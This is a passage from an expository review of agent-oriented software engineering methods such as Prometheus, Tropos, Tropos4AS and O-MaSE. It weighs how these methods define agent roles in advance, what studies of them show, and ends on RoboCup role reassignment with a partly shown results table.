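This can produce a great deal of variety. Padgham and Thangarajah (2011), in *Agent Oriented Software Engineering*, suppose that an agent has two plans for every goal and four subgoals in each plan, with this structure continuing for three levels. A programmer would have to write 146 plans: 2 for the top goal, 16 for its subgoals and 128 for the subgoals below them. If the steps of the lowest plans involve no further choice, the agent has 2 ways to achieve a goal on the lowest level, 2 × 2⁴ = 32 on the middle level and 2 × 32⁴ = 2,097,152 at the top. Context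 conditions rule out many of these combinations in any given situation, but the calculation shows why a fixed role need not mean a fixed sequence of actions.

Suppose that a courier tells the bookshop a parcel is running late. This fits the warehouse manager's existing role, and a designer could provide three plans:

```
EVENT:   delivery delayed (customer, book, days)        (illustration)
PLAN A   context: days ≤ 2
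         → have customer relations email the new date
PLAN B   context: days > 2 and another copy in stock
         → send that copy with a different courier
PLAN C   context: days > 2
         → have customer relations offer a refund
```

In Prometheus, the designer records whether an event is covered (at least one plan always applies) and whether it is unambiguous (no more than one plan ever applies). The late parcel is covered, but it is ambiguous when the delay is long and the shop has another copy, because plans B and C both apply. The agent therefore also needs a preference for plan B. The ambiguity is useful because the agent can fall back on plan C if the second courier refuses the parcel. Restricting plan C to cases where the shop has no other copy would make the event unambiguous, but the agent would then have nothing to try after plan B failed.

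Suppose that a customer emails to offer the shop a box of second-hand books. The system receives the message, since customer emails are among its percepts, but no agent has a plan for buying from customers. The designer could cover the event by adding a plan that forwards unfamiliar emails to the staff, but the system still could not buy the books. It would need an agent to value them, a message asking the warehouse manager to make room, and a way to pay the customer. The designer would have to write a new role, assign it to an agent and revise the protocols.

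The bookshop can adapt in ways that its designer foresaw. It can also create more shop assistants when more customers arrive, but it cannot create a new kind of agent. Learning researchers complain that predefined responsibilities keep a system from adapting, which is too strong for the late parcel but correct for the second-hand books.

Designers can add learning to an agent's plans while keeping the roles they wrote. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) cites research on learning the context conditions for plan selection and on using language models to generate plans for a BDI agent's goals. Learned context conditions could improve the choice between a replacement and a refund. Generated plans might even help with the second-hand books, if the agent already had a goal of buying them.

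### Rigid messages and changing factories

The protocols restrict the agents more than the plans do. In *Hermes*, Cheong and Winikoff argue that designing interactions as permitted sequences of messages unnecessarily limits an agent's autonomy. An agent may have several ways to reach a goal and still get stuck because the protocol does not allow the message it needs to send. In their method, also called Hermes, designers start from the goals of an interaction.

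Cheong and Winikoff (2013) tested the argument with 13 people, who each designed the interactions for a system that manages meetings. Seven used Prometheus and six used Hermes. The Prometheus designs had significantly fewer paths through the interaction and handled a set of exceptional situations significantly worse. They also covered the given scenario less well, though their designers finished significantly faster and felt more strongly that their designs were easy to follow. The groups were small, and Winikoff had helped to develop both methods. Still, both groups specified the interactions in advance, so designing in advance cannot explain the difference, which suggests that some of the rigidity of designed systems comes from what designers write down.

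Fletcher (2007), in *Evaluating the Prometheus methodology through a case study*, applied Prometheus to an industrial system for handling materials, which is a harder test of roles than the bookshop. He found it very suitable for static interactions, but not powerful enough for new types of agent and service, or for reconfiguring the manufacturing process while it is running. This is one case, but it matches the bookshop's trouble with the second-hand books, and the learning researchers could fairly cite it to support their objection.

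### Checks and experience

A Prometheus design consists of many linked documents, and a change to one can make others wrong. Padgham and colleagues built the Prometheus Design Tool to catch such errors. The tool prevents some of them, such as giving two goals the same name or letting a plan write to data that its agent may only read. On request, it also lists less obvious problems, such as data that an agent writes but never reads, or a mismatch between a protocol and the messages that agents exchange. When the designer assigns a role to an agent, the tool automatically gives the agent the role's goals.

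Abushark, Thangarajah and colleagues (2015) later developed a way to check an agent's plans against the scenarios and goals before any code is written. Such checks can show a designer that a scenario calls for a payment that no plan provides for. They don't help with scenarios that nobody thought of.

Early evidence that people could use Prometheus came mostly from classrooms. Padgham and Winikoff report that a class of third-year students designed and built working systems with it. A second-year student, given a description of the method and deliberately little help, built a system to control a simulated manufacturing cell. In 2005, Padgham and colleagues added that their students' agent systems had improved substantially since a well-defined method was introduced, and that design documents were noticeably better with the tool. These reports make it credible that beginners can learn Prometheus,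 but they do not show how much of the improvement came from the method, because the teachers were judging their own method and describe no comparison group.

The industrial figures look more impressive but are less relevant to Prometheus. Padgham and Thangarajah cite a study at a large logistics company that measured output in function points, a measure of how much a program does for its users. Six agent projects averaged 2.11 function points a day, against 0.45 for the company's other Java projects. The figures come from Benfield, whose own company built agent systems, and Padgham and Thangarajah do not say that the six teams used Prometheus. The comparison may favour agents in general, but it is not evidence about how to define their roles.

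Padgham and Thangarajah also acknowledge that industry does not use agent systems widely. *Prometheus Research Directions* (Padgham, Thangarajah and Winikoff, 2014) describes Prometheus as mainly a tool for teaching and research. Prometheus is still in use, for instance in *Smart and Efficient IoT-Based Irrigation System Design* (2025).

### Seven designs for a meeting scheduler

Khallouf and Winikoff (2009), in *The goal-oriented design of agent systems*, test more directly how well designers can work with Prometheus. They had noticed that designers identify goals early and then lose track of them. A scenario includes goals as steps, but the message diagrams that designers derive from it leave them out. By the time somebody writes a plan, it may be unclear which goal the plan is for. Khallouf and Winikoff propose three changes: a diagram that shows how goals are connected, goals in the diagrams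 that describe sequences of events, and additional consistency checks. They also compare the original and refined methods in an experiment.

An earlier workshop paper, *Towards Goal-Oriented Design of Agent Systems* (2005), describes in detail an evaluation of the second change. The task was to design a system that schedules meetings and moves existing ones when necessary. Khallouf and Winikoff each made one design with the original Prometheus and one with the refined version, in opposite orders. Three other participants, all familiar with Prometheus, made one design each; one used the original and two used the refined version. Khallouf and Winikoff had hoped that everybody would try both versions, but this took too long, and only one of the three other participants submitted a relatively complete design.

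The refinement helped most with protocols. Both authors' protocols were much easier to follow when they included goals. The participant who used the original method produced equally readable protocols by adding the agents' actions to them. All the designers had great difficulty with process diagrams, which show what an agent does between receiving one message and sending the next. The participant who used the original method found this stage "somewhat unguided". Of the two participants who used the refined method, one also complained of too little information, and the other drew a mostly incorrect diagram, which Khallouf and Winikoff attribute to lack of time and attention.

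The refinement also seemed to make it easier to connect plans with goals. The participant with the original method later assigned some goals to the wrong capabilities and some to the wrong agents. But the two participants with the refined method never completed detailed design, so this part of the comparison depends largely on Khallouf and Winikoff's own work. They describe the evaluation as too small for statistics or strong conclusions.

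The difficulties are perhaps more informative than the comparison. The paper's acknowledgements thank three people for participating in the testing and evaluation, including Lin Padgham, who helped to invent Prometheus. Apparently even experts could not easily finish a design for a fairly small system in the time they had, even though Khallouf and Winikoff gave every participant a completed system specification. The specification already included the functionalities, so no participant had to work out the roles from scratch.

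## Tropos and the cultural information service in Trentino

Designers who use Tropos begin by asking who wants the system and why, before anyone has described it. This is an earlier start than in Prometheus, where designers can lose track of which goal a plan serves. *Tropos* (2004), by Bresciani, Perini and colleagues, explains the method with the eCulture System, a web service that offers information about museums, exhibitions and other cultural events in the Italian province of Trentino. The provincial government funded the real system. The published example is simpler, and a non-disclosure agreement required changes to some details.

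Many of the modelling ideas in Tropos come from i*, a framework Eric Yu developed in the 1990s. Yu wanted to describe work involving several participants, both people and programs, and to record why software exists as well as what it does. Analysts used i* for tasks such as redesigning business processes, but Yu did not develop it with agent programming in mind. Tropos adopts his actors, goals and dependencies and uses them through the design and coding of BDI agents.

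### Actors and what they need from one another

An actor in Tropos is anything that has its own goals, and it may be an agent, a role or a position. An agent is a particular person, organisation or program. Bresciani and colleagues define a role as a general description of how an actor behaves in a particular setting, and a position as a set of roles that one agent typically plays. In the conference designed with Gaia, the position of programme chair would cover the roles of paper partitioner and review collector, and the agent would be the professor who holds that position.

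The eCulture example begins with four actors: the province, the museums, visitors to Trentino and its citizens. A citizen's goal of getting cultural information is a hard goal because there is a clear test of whether it has been met. A visitor's goal of enjoying the visit is a softgoal, which has no such test and can only be met well enough. Designers mostly use softgoals for qualities such as ease of use. With no clear test to apply, they record which other goals help or hinder a softgoal, using marks from `++` (enough to achieve it) to `--` (enough to prevent it).

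A plan is a way of doing something, and a resource is a physical object or a piece of information. A capability is an actor's ability to choose and carry out a plan to achieve a goal when a certain event occurs and the conditions are right.

Dependencies connect the actors. One actor, the depender, relies on another, the dependee, to achieve a goal, carry out a plan or deliver a resource. The thing that the depender needs is the dependum. Designers draw dependencies as arrows in a diagram, but one of them could be written out like this:

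```
DEPENDER:   Citizen
DEPENDEE:   Province
DEPENDUM:   eCulture System available   (a goal)
WHY:        use eCulture System         (a plan of the citizen's)
```

The dependency lets the citizen do something that would otherwise be harder or impossible. It also makes the citizen vulnerable, because the plan fails if the province does not deliver.

### From a citizen's wish to an agent's duty

Tropos has five phases: early requirements, late requirements, architectural design, detailed design and implementation. The citizen's goal of getting cultural information appears in every phase.

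In early requirements, the model contains only the stakeholders, and they, rather than the design team, decide their goals. The citizen can get cultural information by visiting institutions in person or by visiting cultural websites. The second option requires the eCulture System and an internet connection, so the citizen depends on the province to provide both and to make the system usable. The province has its own reasons to agree, because building the system should increase internet use in Trentino and contribute to a softgoal that citizens also expect the province to meet, spending their taxes well.

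In late requirements, the designer adds the system to the model as a new actor. The province delegates to it the goal of providing cultural services, which has four parts: information, reservations, educational services and virtual visits, for instance to Rome in Caesar's time. The citizen now depends directly on the system for cultural information, which the system can search for by subject area, place, keyword or period. To search by subject area, the system needs the citizen to specify the area in a form, and the museums to describe their sources and answer its queries.

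In architectural design, the designer divides the system into sub-actors. An Info Broker takes over the goal of providing information, and three smaller sub-actors handle the search by subject area. The Area Classifier identifies the area the citizen means, the Info Searcher queries suitable sources, and the Results Synthesizer combines the answers. The designer then lists the capabilities each arrow into or out of a sub-actor requires. For example, the Area Classifier must be able to receive the form, classify the area and pass on the result.

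Finally, the designer gives the capabilities to types of agent. Gaia's designers assign whole roles to agents, but here the designer splits each of the three sub-actors:

| Sub-actor | Capabilities that go to the Query Handler | Capability that goes to a specialist agent |
|---|---|---|
| Area Classifier | Receive the form, pass on the area | Classify the area (Classifier) |
| Info Searcher | Receive the area, compose and send queries, pass on details of the query | Find sources (Searcher) |
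| Results Synthesizer | Receive the query details and results, pass on the results | Combine the results (Synthesizer) |

So the Classifier agent classifies subject areas because the Info Searcher has to know which sources to ask, and the Info Searcher asks them because a citizen wants cultural information. But no single agent in the finished system corresponds to the Area Classifier. Dividing the work this way also creates a need that is missing from the diagram of sub-actors, because the Query Handler receives the form and has to get the Classifier to interpret it. Bresciani and colleagues acknowledge that other assignments are possible and the choice depends on the designer.

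The system makes one small choice at run time, which is which agent will handle a citizen's request for information. The user interface agent gets the address of a suitable agent from a directory, so a programmer could add a second Query Handler without rewriting the interface. But the design contains only one type of agent for this job, so the directory would be choosing between copies.

### What a dependency adds to a role

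Gaia's form for the conference reviewer could include a duty to return the review on time, but it had no entry for who needs the review or why. Tropos records both in a dependency. If the Area Classifier stops working, a designer can follow the arrows to the Info Searcher and from there to the citizen, who gets no results.

The goal diagrams also help a designer judge how much a failure matters. Without the Area Classifier, a citizen can still search by keyword, place or period, or go to a museum. If the museums stopped answering queries, all four kinds of search would probably fail, because they have almost the same parts. Role descriptions could list these two duties in the same way, without showing that one matters much more than the other.

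A dependency still records only a need, which the other party may never have agreed to meet. The eCulture System depends on the museums for answers, but the arrow does not show that any museum has promised to give them. Chopra and Singh's commitments would supply this information. The reason for a dependency is also optional, so a hurried designer can leave it out.

Even when the designer records a reason, the program may not include it. Bresciani and colleagues built their agents with JACK, the platform that Prometheus's developers also worked with. The code that defines the user interface agent lists its capabilities and the events it handles, but not the citizen's goal. A programmer can look up the reason for a capability in the diagrams, which the agent has no access to.

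### Is Tropos only for tasks with a clear structure?

In this 2004 paper, the eCulture agents search for cultural information, and building the software is the designer's task. Wang and colleagues, however, cite the paper for software engineering, their example of the clearly structured tasks they say methods like Tropos are designed for.

Bresciani and colleagues describe the method's purpose in almost the opposite way. They justify agent programming by the need for "open architectures that continuously change and evolve", and list electronic commerce and air-traffic control among the suitable applications. The name Tropos comes from a Greek word they translate as "easily changeable" or "easily adaptable". They advise against using the method for compilers and embedded software, which perform some of the most clearly structured tasks in computing and whose surroundings are themselves engineered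 systems without identifiable stakeholders.

The objection is stronger when applied to what a Tropos model can express. Bresciani and colleagues present goal analysis as an algorithm in which the designer can break each goal into subgoals, choose a plan for it, delegate it to an existing actor, create a new actor for it, or give it up as unachievable. They state that software engineers carry out this process at design time. Agents could reorganise themselves if they could do the same while running. The finished model contains a fixed set of actors and dependencies. It may offer alternatives, such as the four kinds of search, but it cannot specify when an agent should switch between them.

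Bresciani and colleagues argue that explicit goals and plans make it easier for a system to adapt at run time, but the eCulture example does not demonstrate such adaptation. They also consider the 2004 version of Tropos unsuitable for agents that need advanced reasoning about plans, goals and negotiation, and say it does not yet fully cover some activities, including maintenance.

Wang and colleagues are therefore right that Tropos relies on predefined roles, but the paper they cite does not support their explanation. The inventors of Tropos wanted to build software for changing environments, yet they still had designers define the roles in advance.

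### Keeping the goals while the system runs

Morandini (2011) tried to close part of this gap in his doctoral thesis at the University of Trento, *Goal-Oriented Development of Self-Adaptive Systems*, which Anna Perini of the Tropos team co-supervised. The thesis presents an extension called Tropos4AS ("Tropos for self-adaptive systems"). An agent built with it carries its goal model in its program and consults it while running.

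Morandini first has the designer list the things that an agent can sense or use, such as a floor, a battery or a dirt sensor. The designer then attaches conditions to the goals, which the agent checks against what it senses. An achieve goal ends once a certain state is reached, a perform goal ends when the agent has successfully carried out an activity, and a maintain goal becomes active again whenever a desired state is lost. One goal can also inhibit another. Part of Morandini's design for a cleaning robot looks like this in simplified form:

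```
GOAL:       MaintainBatteryLoaded   (a maintain goal)
MAINTAIN:   charge > 10%
TARGET:     charge > 99%
INHIBITS:   MaintainPlaceClean
```

When the charge falls to 10%, the robot stops cleaning and recharges until the battery is almost full. Without the separate target, it would go back to work at 11% and soon have to stop again.

A software tool translates the goal model into code for Jadex, a platform for BDI agents. Jadex has no built-in support for goal hierarchies, so the tool generates extra plans solely to start the subgoals. It also stores the structure of the goal model in the agent's beliefs.

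Suppose the robot is cleaning an office and finds gravel left by bricklayers. The goal of cleaning offices applies only to fine dirt, so the robot drops that goal and returns to the parent goal of keeping the place clean. It then switches to the goal of cleaning outside areas and removes the gravel. In ordinary Tropos, achieving one of several alternative subgoals achieves the parent goal, so the robot would be finished. In Tropos4AS, the parent goal has its own condition, that the area is clean. Dust remains, so the robot resumes cleaning the office.

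Agents can also use softgoals to make such choices. In a simulated travel agency, Morandini gave each softgoal an importance between 0 and 1 for each type of customer. Comfort was set at 1 and reasonable cost at 0.1 for business customers, while the values for students were 0.2 and 1. When both asked for a room and a flight, the agent kept the same role but chose a business flight and a hotel for the business customer, and a cheap flight and a bed and breakfast for the student.

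In the last addition, the designer asks how each goal might fail, which warning signs the agent could detect, and how it could respond. If the robot detects mud, which its normal plans do not cover, it can mop slowly and rinse the mop often. The designer may keep such recovery activities separate from the normal goals so that rare emergencies do not clutter the main model.

Morandini accepts an argument by Berry and colleagues that a system can repair only the faults its builders anticipated. The robot can cope with mud, for example, because a designer anticipated it. Tropos4AS is therefore a limited answer to the complaint that designers may lack the necessary knowledge, although it makes better use of the knowledge they have.

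### Testing the robot and the diagrams

Morandini and two colleagues developed five versions of a second cleaning robot, all in simulation. The first version existed only as a model. They ran each of the other four 1,000 times, for 30 seconds each, in automatically generated surroundings with different arrangements of waste, obstacles, bins and charging stations.

| Version | Main change | Average waste collected per run | Average crashes per run | Flat batteries in 1,000 runs |
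|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | First working program | 11.7 | 19.9 | 14 |
| 3 | Avoids obstacles | 8.1 | 0.17 | 13 |
| 4 | Also cleans up wet waste | 13.6 | 0.13 | 33 |
| 5 | Heads for the nearest known waste | 14.2 | 0.10 | 16 |

The third version collected less because it kept its distance from obstacles and took longer routes. Morandini suggests that the fourth ran out of power more often because it made more trips to the bins, some of which were far from a charging station.

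The figures show that a team can turn these goal models into a working program and improve it, but not how much the robot gained from adapting by itself, because people made the changes between versions and there was no robot built with ordinary Tropos for comparison. Morandini also reports that behaviour was hard to understand and debug when several goals were active at once. This weakens one of the attractions of designed agents, that people can predict what they will do.

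Two experiments tested the diagrams on people. The 12 participants all came from one research centre. Six were researchers, and the rest were doctoral students and programmers. In the first experiment, they drew models of two small systems on paper, one with Tropos and the other with Tropos4AS. One system monitored whether elderly patients took their meals and medicine, and the other controlled a washing machine. Half of the participants started with each method, and the systems were balanced in the same way. An expert then checked every model against a normal and an exceptional scenario. In one of the exceptional scenarios, a patient missed both breakfast and lunch, and the system was supposed to send a reminder and eventually call a care assistant.

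The median score was 4 out of 4 for Tropos4AS and 3 out of 4 for Tropos. The Tropos4AS models took longer to draw, with a median of 75 minutes against 49.5 for Tropos. Participants did not rate the effort as higher, and Morandini writes in his concluding chapter that it does not seem to have been significantly higher. This contradicts his own measurements, which show a statistically significant difference in time.

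About three months later, the same people had 12 minutes per system to answer five questions using a finished model and the written requirements. The median share of correct items in their answers was 90% with Tropos4AS and 70% with Tropos. They also found more of the correct items with Tropos4AS (75%) than with Tropos (58%).

These results make it plausible that the extra notation helps people describe and understand adaptive systems. But Morandini prepared the models for the second experiment and marked the answers himself. He also chose systems that must handle exceptions, for which Tropos4AS has special symbols that Tropos lacks. Neither experiment involved running a system, so they cannot show that agents built with Tropos4AS adapt better.

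### What remains with the designer

Tropos4AS leaves all three decisions about roles to the designer. Before its additional steps begin, the designer has already decided which roles exist by dividing the system into sub-actors and delegating goals to them. The designer also writes the roles' content, including the conditions and recovery activities, and turns each sub-actor into one agent. The running agent decides how to pursue its goals. For example, the cleaning robot can switch from office dust to gravel, but it cannot take over another agent's role or invent a new one.

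In a separate chapter, Morandini sketches a way to give agents more control over whom they work with. He combines Tropos4AS with ADELFE, a method for designing agents that reorganise their own cooperation, and applies the combination to assigning reviewers to conference papers. Each paper has an agent that looks for reviewers with matching keywords. If a reviewer's agent cannot help, it suggests others who might. If a reviewer has too many papers, the agent for the paper with the less urgent need has to look elsewhere. The designer still defines what both kinds of agent do, but the agents decide among themselves who reviews what. Morandini left the implementation to future work.

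## One conference system designed with three toolkits

At a workshop in Hawaii in May 2007, the developers of design tools for three methods, Tropos, Prometheus and O-MaSE, each demonstrated their tool by designing a conference management system. Gaia was not included, although its running example is also conference reviewing. *Using three AOSE toolkits to develop a sample design* (DeLoach, Padgham and colleagues, 2009) compares the resulting designs (AOSE stands for agent-oriented software engineering).

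Scott DeLoach created O-MaSE, short for Organization-based Multiagent Systems Engineering. It grew out of object-oriented programming, and developers use only the design tasks their project needs. Each team included people who had helped develop the method it used.

All the teams worked from a paragraph DeLoach published in 2002. In it, authors submit papers and receive a number. The programme committee reviews the papers or asks referees to review them, somebody decides which to accept, and authors whose papers are accepted send final versions for printing. The paragraph does not identify any agents or specify who makes the decisions.

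### Three routes to four agents

The Tropos team began by modelling the people involved, and its first diagrams show authors, reviewers, the committee, its chair and the publisher, but no software. The committee depends on the chair to manage the conference, and one of the chair's softgoals, better papers, contributes to another, the quality of the conference. The team then added the system as a new actor and divided it into four sub-actors, which became the agents.

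The Prometheus team began with four scenarios: getting papers, reviewing them, selecting them and printing the proceedings. In the reviewing scenario, the system invites reviewers, asks which papers they would like, assigns the papers and collects the reports. The team grouped the resulting goals into roles and the roles into agents. For example, they gave the roles of assigning papers and managing reviews to the same agent.

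The O-MaSE team began with a tree of goals and added the events that create new goals while the system runs. Whenever the chair puts together a set of papers, the system adds a goal of finding reviewers for it. Each reviewer assignment then adds a goal of getting the set reviewed. Ten sets with three reviewers each would produce ten goals of finding reviewers and thirty of getting a set reviewed. The number of goals grows with the conference, but the same seven roles pursue them: PaperDB, Partitioner, Assigner, PCreviewer, ReviewCollector, DecisionMaker and FinalsCollector.

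All three designs ended up with four types of agent:

| Work | Tropos | Prometheus | O-MaSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving papers | Paper Manager | Papers manager | Database |
| Assigning papers | Review Manager | Review manager | PCmember |
| Dealing with each reviewer | Review Manager | Review manager | Referee |
| Collecting reviews | Review Manager | Review manager | PCchair |
| Handling decisions | Conference Manager | Selections manager | PCchair |
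| Producing the proceedings | Proceedings Manager | Publishing manager | Database |

Some of the Tropos entries are inferences from the agents' names, because the description does not list every duty. The O-MaSE description assigns six roles, two each to PCmember and PCchair and one each to Referee and Database, but omits FinalsCollector, the role that sends the final papers to the printer. The Database agent probably does this job, since it deals with the printer. The O-MaSE tool warns a designer when a lowest-level goal has no role, but none of the checks that DeLoach and colleagues list would detect a role without an agent.

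The Tropos and Prometheus designs are nearly the same, and their agents mostly correspond to stages of the work. In the O-MaSE design, three of the agents correspond to people. The referee in the Gaia example who wants to use his own personal agent could therefore substitute it for O-MaSE's Referee agent, if it followed the same protocols. The other two designs have no referee's agent to replace. If the committee wanted to let reviewers swap papers, however, the Prometheus team could make most of the change inside the Review manager, while the O-MaSE team would probably have to revise at least the Referee and PCmember agents and the messages between them.

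### How much did the method matter?

DeLoach and colleagues conclude that there is "substantial similarity" between the approaches and the design questions they support. Some of that similarity was there from the start. The conference example had circulated since 1998, and four of the O-MaSE roles closely match the partitioner, allocator, reviewer and collector in Gaia's design. The teams also divided the work by the same rule of thumb, keeping each agent coherent and the links between agents few. So the agreement is only weak evidence that a conference has a natural set of roles that any good designer would find.

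The differences are just as hard to attribute to the methods. In the Prometheus design, committee members give their opinions before the chair decides. In the O-MaSE design, the chair selects the papers without this step. O-MaSE allows a designer to add a protocol for opinions, and DeLoach's paragraph didn't specify whether to include one. Because only one team used each method, we can't separate the method's effect from the team's habits.

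The methods had a clearer effect on what the designers wrote down. Tropos has a symbol for softgoals such as conference quality. Prometheus designers can only mention them in a note, and O-MaSE has no place for them. Prometheus and O-MaSE designers specify the messages between agents soon after they choose the agents, while Tropos designers leave this until they work out each agent's plans. The Tropos tool also uses one symbol for both agents and roles, and the terms are interchangeable when the designer divides up the system. Moving a role from one agent to another would be easier in the other two methods, which keep roles separate from agents until the designer assigns them.

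The Prometheus team noticed late in the exercise, while designing the agents' internals, that the system needed a timer to start asking reviewers for their preferences and a way for reviewers to refuse a paper because of a conflict of interest. The tool copied both into the earlier diagrams, where the team could connect them to the rest of the design. This gives some support to the complaint that designers lack the necessary knowledge, since even experts working on a familiar example had missed something. But they found the omissions before anyone had built the system, when correcting them was easy. The refusal also relies on the reviewer's honesty. DeLoach and colleagues describe no equivalent in any of the three designs to Gaia's rule that authors may not review their own papers.

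The exercise shows that people who develop these methods can take a short description as far as detailed design. The Tropos team also generated code for two of the four agents in its design. But DeLoach and colleagues do not report how long the designs took or how many mistakes they contained, and did not use any of them to run a conference.

In *Modeling the Multiple Sclerosis Brain Disease Using Agents*, Muqaddas and Niazi (2017) used Gaia, Tropos and MaSE, the predecessor of O-MaSE, to model how immune cells damage the coating of nerve fibres. They then built a simulation to reproduce earlier results. Having one team use all three methods removes differences in skill between teams, but a team understands a disease better after modelling it once. Other researchers had already built the same model without any of these methods, so the simulation is weak evidence that the methods are needed.

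### Checklists

Many comparisons of agent-oriented methods are checklists. Sturm and Shehory's *A framework for evaluating agent-oriented methodologies* lists what an evaluator should examine in a method, namely its concepts, notation, process and pragmatics (practical matters such as the available tools), and applies the list to Gaia. Dam and Winikoff's *Comparing agent-oriented methodologies* (2004) uses similar headings for MaSE, Prometheus and Tropos. To make the judgements more objective, it adds an experimental evaluation and a questionnaire sent to the methods' creators. The creators know their methods well but have a reason to be generous, and Winikoff himself is one of the inventors of Prometheus.

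A designer can learn from a checklist that a method has no notation for softgoals, but not whether a system will be worse without one. Checklist entries are also sometimes wrong. Ehimwenma and Krishnamoorthy (2021), in *Design and analysis of a multi-agent e-learning system using prometheus design tool*, compared Gaia, Tropos and Prometheus and chose Prometheus for a system of five agents that tests students' knowledge of SQL, a database language. They treat the softgoals of Tropos as equivalent to the subgoals of Prometheus, but a subgoal is part of a larger goal and, unlike a softgoal, may have a clear test of success.

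*Understanding Agent-Oriented Software Engineering methodologies* (Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández, 2015) compares which phases of a program's life each method covers. It distinguishes nine, from deciding whether a project is viable to taking the finished product out of service. Gaia covers only requirements and design. Tropos and Prometheus cover most of the phases after years of additions, though researchers in the field had only recently begun to deal with testing, installation and maintenance. The count is generous, because a method needs only one activity in a phase to be counted as covering it. Gómez-Sanz also helped to develop INGENIAS, another method that does well in the comparison.

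A project leader still could not tell from all this which method to use. Gómez-Sanz and Pavón considered the question open in *Methodologies for Developing Multi-Agent Systems* (2004). Bonjean, Chella and colleagues later complained that researchers had made much more progress creating methods than evaluating them, and proposed a set of metrics.

### Time, errors and later changes

Measurements of people at work would be better evidence, but few exist. The studies by Khallouf and Winikoff, Cheong and Winikoff, and Morandini had at most 30 participants in total, and in each study the researchers had helped develop at least one of the methods they compared.

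Larger experiments are difficult because designing even a small system takes so long. In *Using a Two-Way Balanced Incomplete Block Design to Comparing an Agent-Oriented Software*, Parandoosh and Kaviani apply a statistical design that could ease this problem to MaSE, Prometheus, Tropos and Gaia. In a balanced incomplete block design, each participant can work with only some of the methods, as long as every pair of methods is assigned to the same number of participants. With four methods and two per participant, six people would cover every pair once. A useful experiment would need several times that number because people differ so much in skill.

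DeLoach and colleagues offer a little evidence about errors and changes. They mention a prototype debugger that uses a system's Prometheus design to detect errors while the program runs, and they report that it helped substantially in a user study. This is an advantage of writing things down in advance, because the debugger relies on a description of what the agents should be doing. They also mention an extended version of the Prometheus tool, tried out in meteorology, that lets experts in a field modify a system themselves. Neither example shows how much roles contribute, since a Prometheus design also contains plans, messages and data.

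Almost all of these studies compare one way of designing roles with another. None of the researchers discussed here ran an experiment to test whether designed roles help at all. Researchers could do this by giving several teams the conference description and asking only half of them to write role specifications before programming. They could count each team's hours and faults, then triple the number of papers submitted to the conference and count again.

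### Why few companies adopted the methods

Agent systems have reached industry, mostly in specialised markets. Pechoucek and Thompson (2006), in *Agents in Industry*, associate them with work such as scheduling, diagnostics and simulation, but write that the technology had suffered from hype and lost momentum despite some successful case studies. *Industrial deployment of multi-agent technologies* (2008), a review with four detailed cases, concludes that companies had not yet used the technology's full potential. The successful systems were not necessarily built with Gaia, Prometheus or Tropos. The applications described so far for these three methods are mostly case studies and research projects.

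The most impressive productivity figures come from a 2006 business case for agents by Benfield and colleagues. At the rates reported for the logistics company, a program of 1,000 function points would take 474 days as an agent project and 2,222 as an ordinary Java project. But Benfield and colleagues sold agent software, so they had an interest in the result. The company also did not build the same programs both ways, so the agent projects may have had easier tasks or better programmers. Even if agents did make the work faster, the gain could have come from a good programming platform rather than from the role definitions.

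Researchers disagree about why uptake stayed small. Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández cite a 2005 roadmap in which Luck and colleagues called the lack of mature methods the fundamental obstacle. DeLoach and colleagues emphasise the need for mature tools. In 2009, Georgeff proposed that agent researchers extend technologies that companies already used, such as service-oriented architectures, which build programs out of separate services. Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández doubt that this would be enough, because industry did not adopt a 1997 agent version of CommonKADS, a successful method for building knowledge-based systems. They think the problem is the neglect of later development phases, since "it is hard to sell a technology whose lifecycle is not completely understood".

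This is plausible, because a company has to maintain a system long after the designers have finished. But Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández infer companies' requirements from software engineering standards rather than by asking companies. People who develop methods may also be too ready to believe that better methods are the answer, when many companies may have found that ordinary programs met their needs. Defining roles in advance is not the cause in any of these explanations, so the small uptake gives little support to the learning researchers' case.

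## Robot soccer and the reassignment of designed roles during play

A designer can define every role in advance and still let the agents decide who fills each one as they work. Stone and Veloso built a team this way for RoboCup, a soccer competition for real and simulated robots, and describe it in *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork* (1999).

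Simulated soccer is a hard test for designed roles because the situation changes from second to second and opponents try to disrupt any plan. Each of the 11 players on a team is a separate program with a limited view and limited stamina. All 22 players share one communication channel. A player can act ten times a second but hears at most five messages a second, and only from nearby, so negotiating every change of role would be too slow.

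### The locker-room agreement

Teams can communicate freely before the game and at half-time. Stone and Veloso use these periods to give every player the same set of rules, which they call a locker-room agreement. The programmers write this agreement, which contains the team's formations, each player's starting role, the conditions for changing formation and the meaning of the messages.

A role here is a position such as left midfielder. It has home coordinates and a home range in which the player may choose its own spot, for example to follow the ball or mark an opponent. It also has a larger maximum range, and a player who leaves it no longer counts as holding the position. The role is flexible because it does not completely determine the player's behaviour, as a rigid role would.

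A formation is a set of positions, one for each player. It also groups positions into units, such as the defenders or the players on the left, and each unit has a captain. Stone and Veloso's team, CMUnited-97, normally starts in a 4-4-2 formation, with four defenders, four midfielders, two forwards and a goalkeeper. The players compare the goal difference with the number of minutes left. If they are losing near the end, they switch to 3-3-4 to attack, and if they are winning, they switch to 8-2-0 to defend. Every player keeps track of the score and the clock, so they can all switch at once without sending messages.

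Players can also swap positions within a formation. The agreement ranks the positions in each unit by importance, and a player normally moves only to a more important position than its own, unless it has already left its position to chase the ball. For example, if the central defender runs upfield after the ball, a nearby defender can take over the centre, which saves the first one the energy of running back. But a swap can also use energy if the new player has to cross the field, so players have to weigh the energy saved against the energy used.

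To keep track of one another, players add their formation and position to every message. When player 8 wants to pass to player 6, it might send this:

```
CMUnited 8       sender's team and number
312              security code
1 0              formation 1, in use since time 0
7                sender's current position
----> 6          meant for player 6
Where are you?   type of message
```

Only player 6 has to answer, but any teammate in range learns that player 8 now holds position 7. If two players have different formations, they use the more recent one. Stone and Veloso tested this rule by having one player change the formation 50 times and announce each change only once. When a midfielder did this, the whole team took an average of 1.3 seconds to switch. When the goalkeeper did it, fewer than half of the teammates could hear the announcement directly, and the switch took 3.4 seconds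 on average and 23.8 at most. Players may therefore disagree about the formation for a while, and Stone and Veloso programmed them to keep playing without waiting for an answer.

### Fixed against flexible teams

Stone and Veloso played three versions of their team against a default team with rigid positions and no set plays, which are planned sequences for restarts such as corner kicks. The players were otherwise identical, and each version played 38 ten-minute games.

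| Version | Won | Drawn | Lost | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible positions and set plays | 34 | 3 | 1 | 223–82 |
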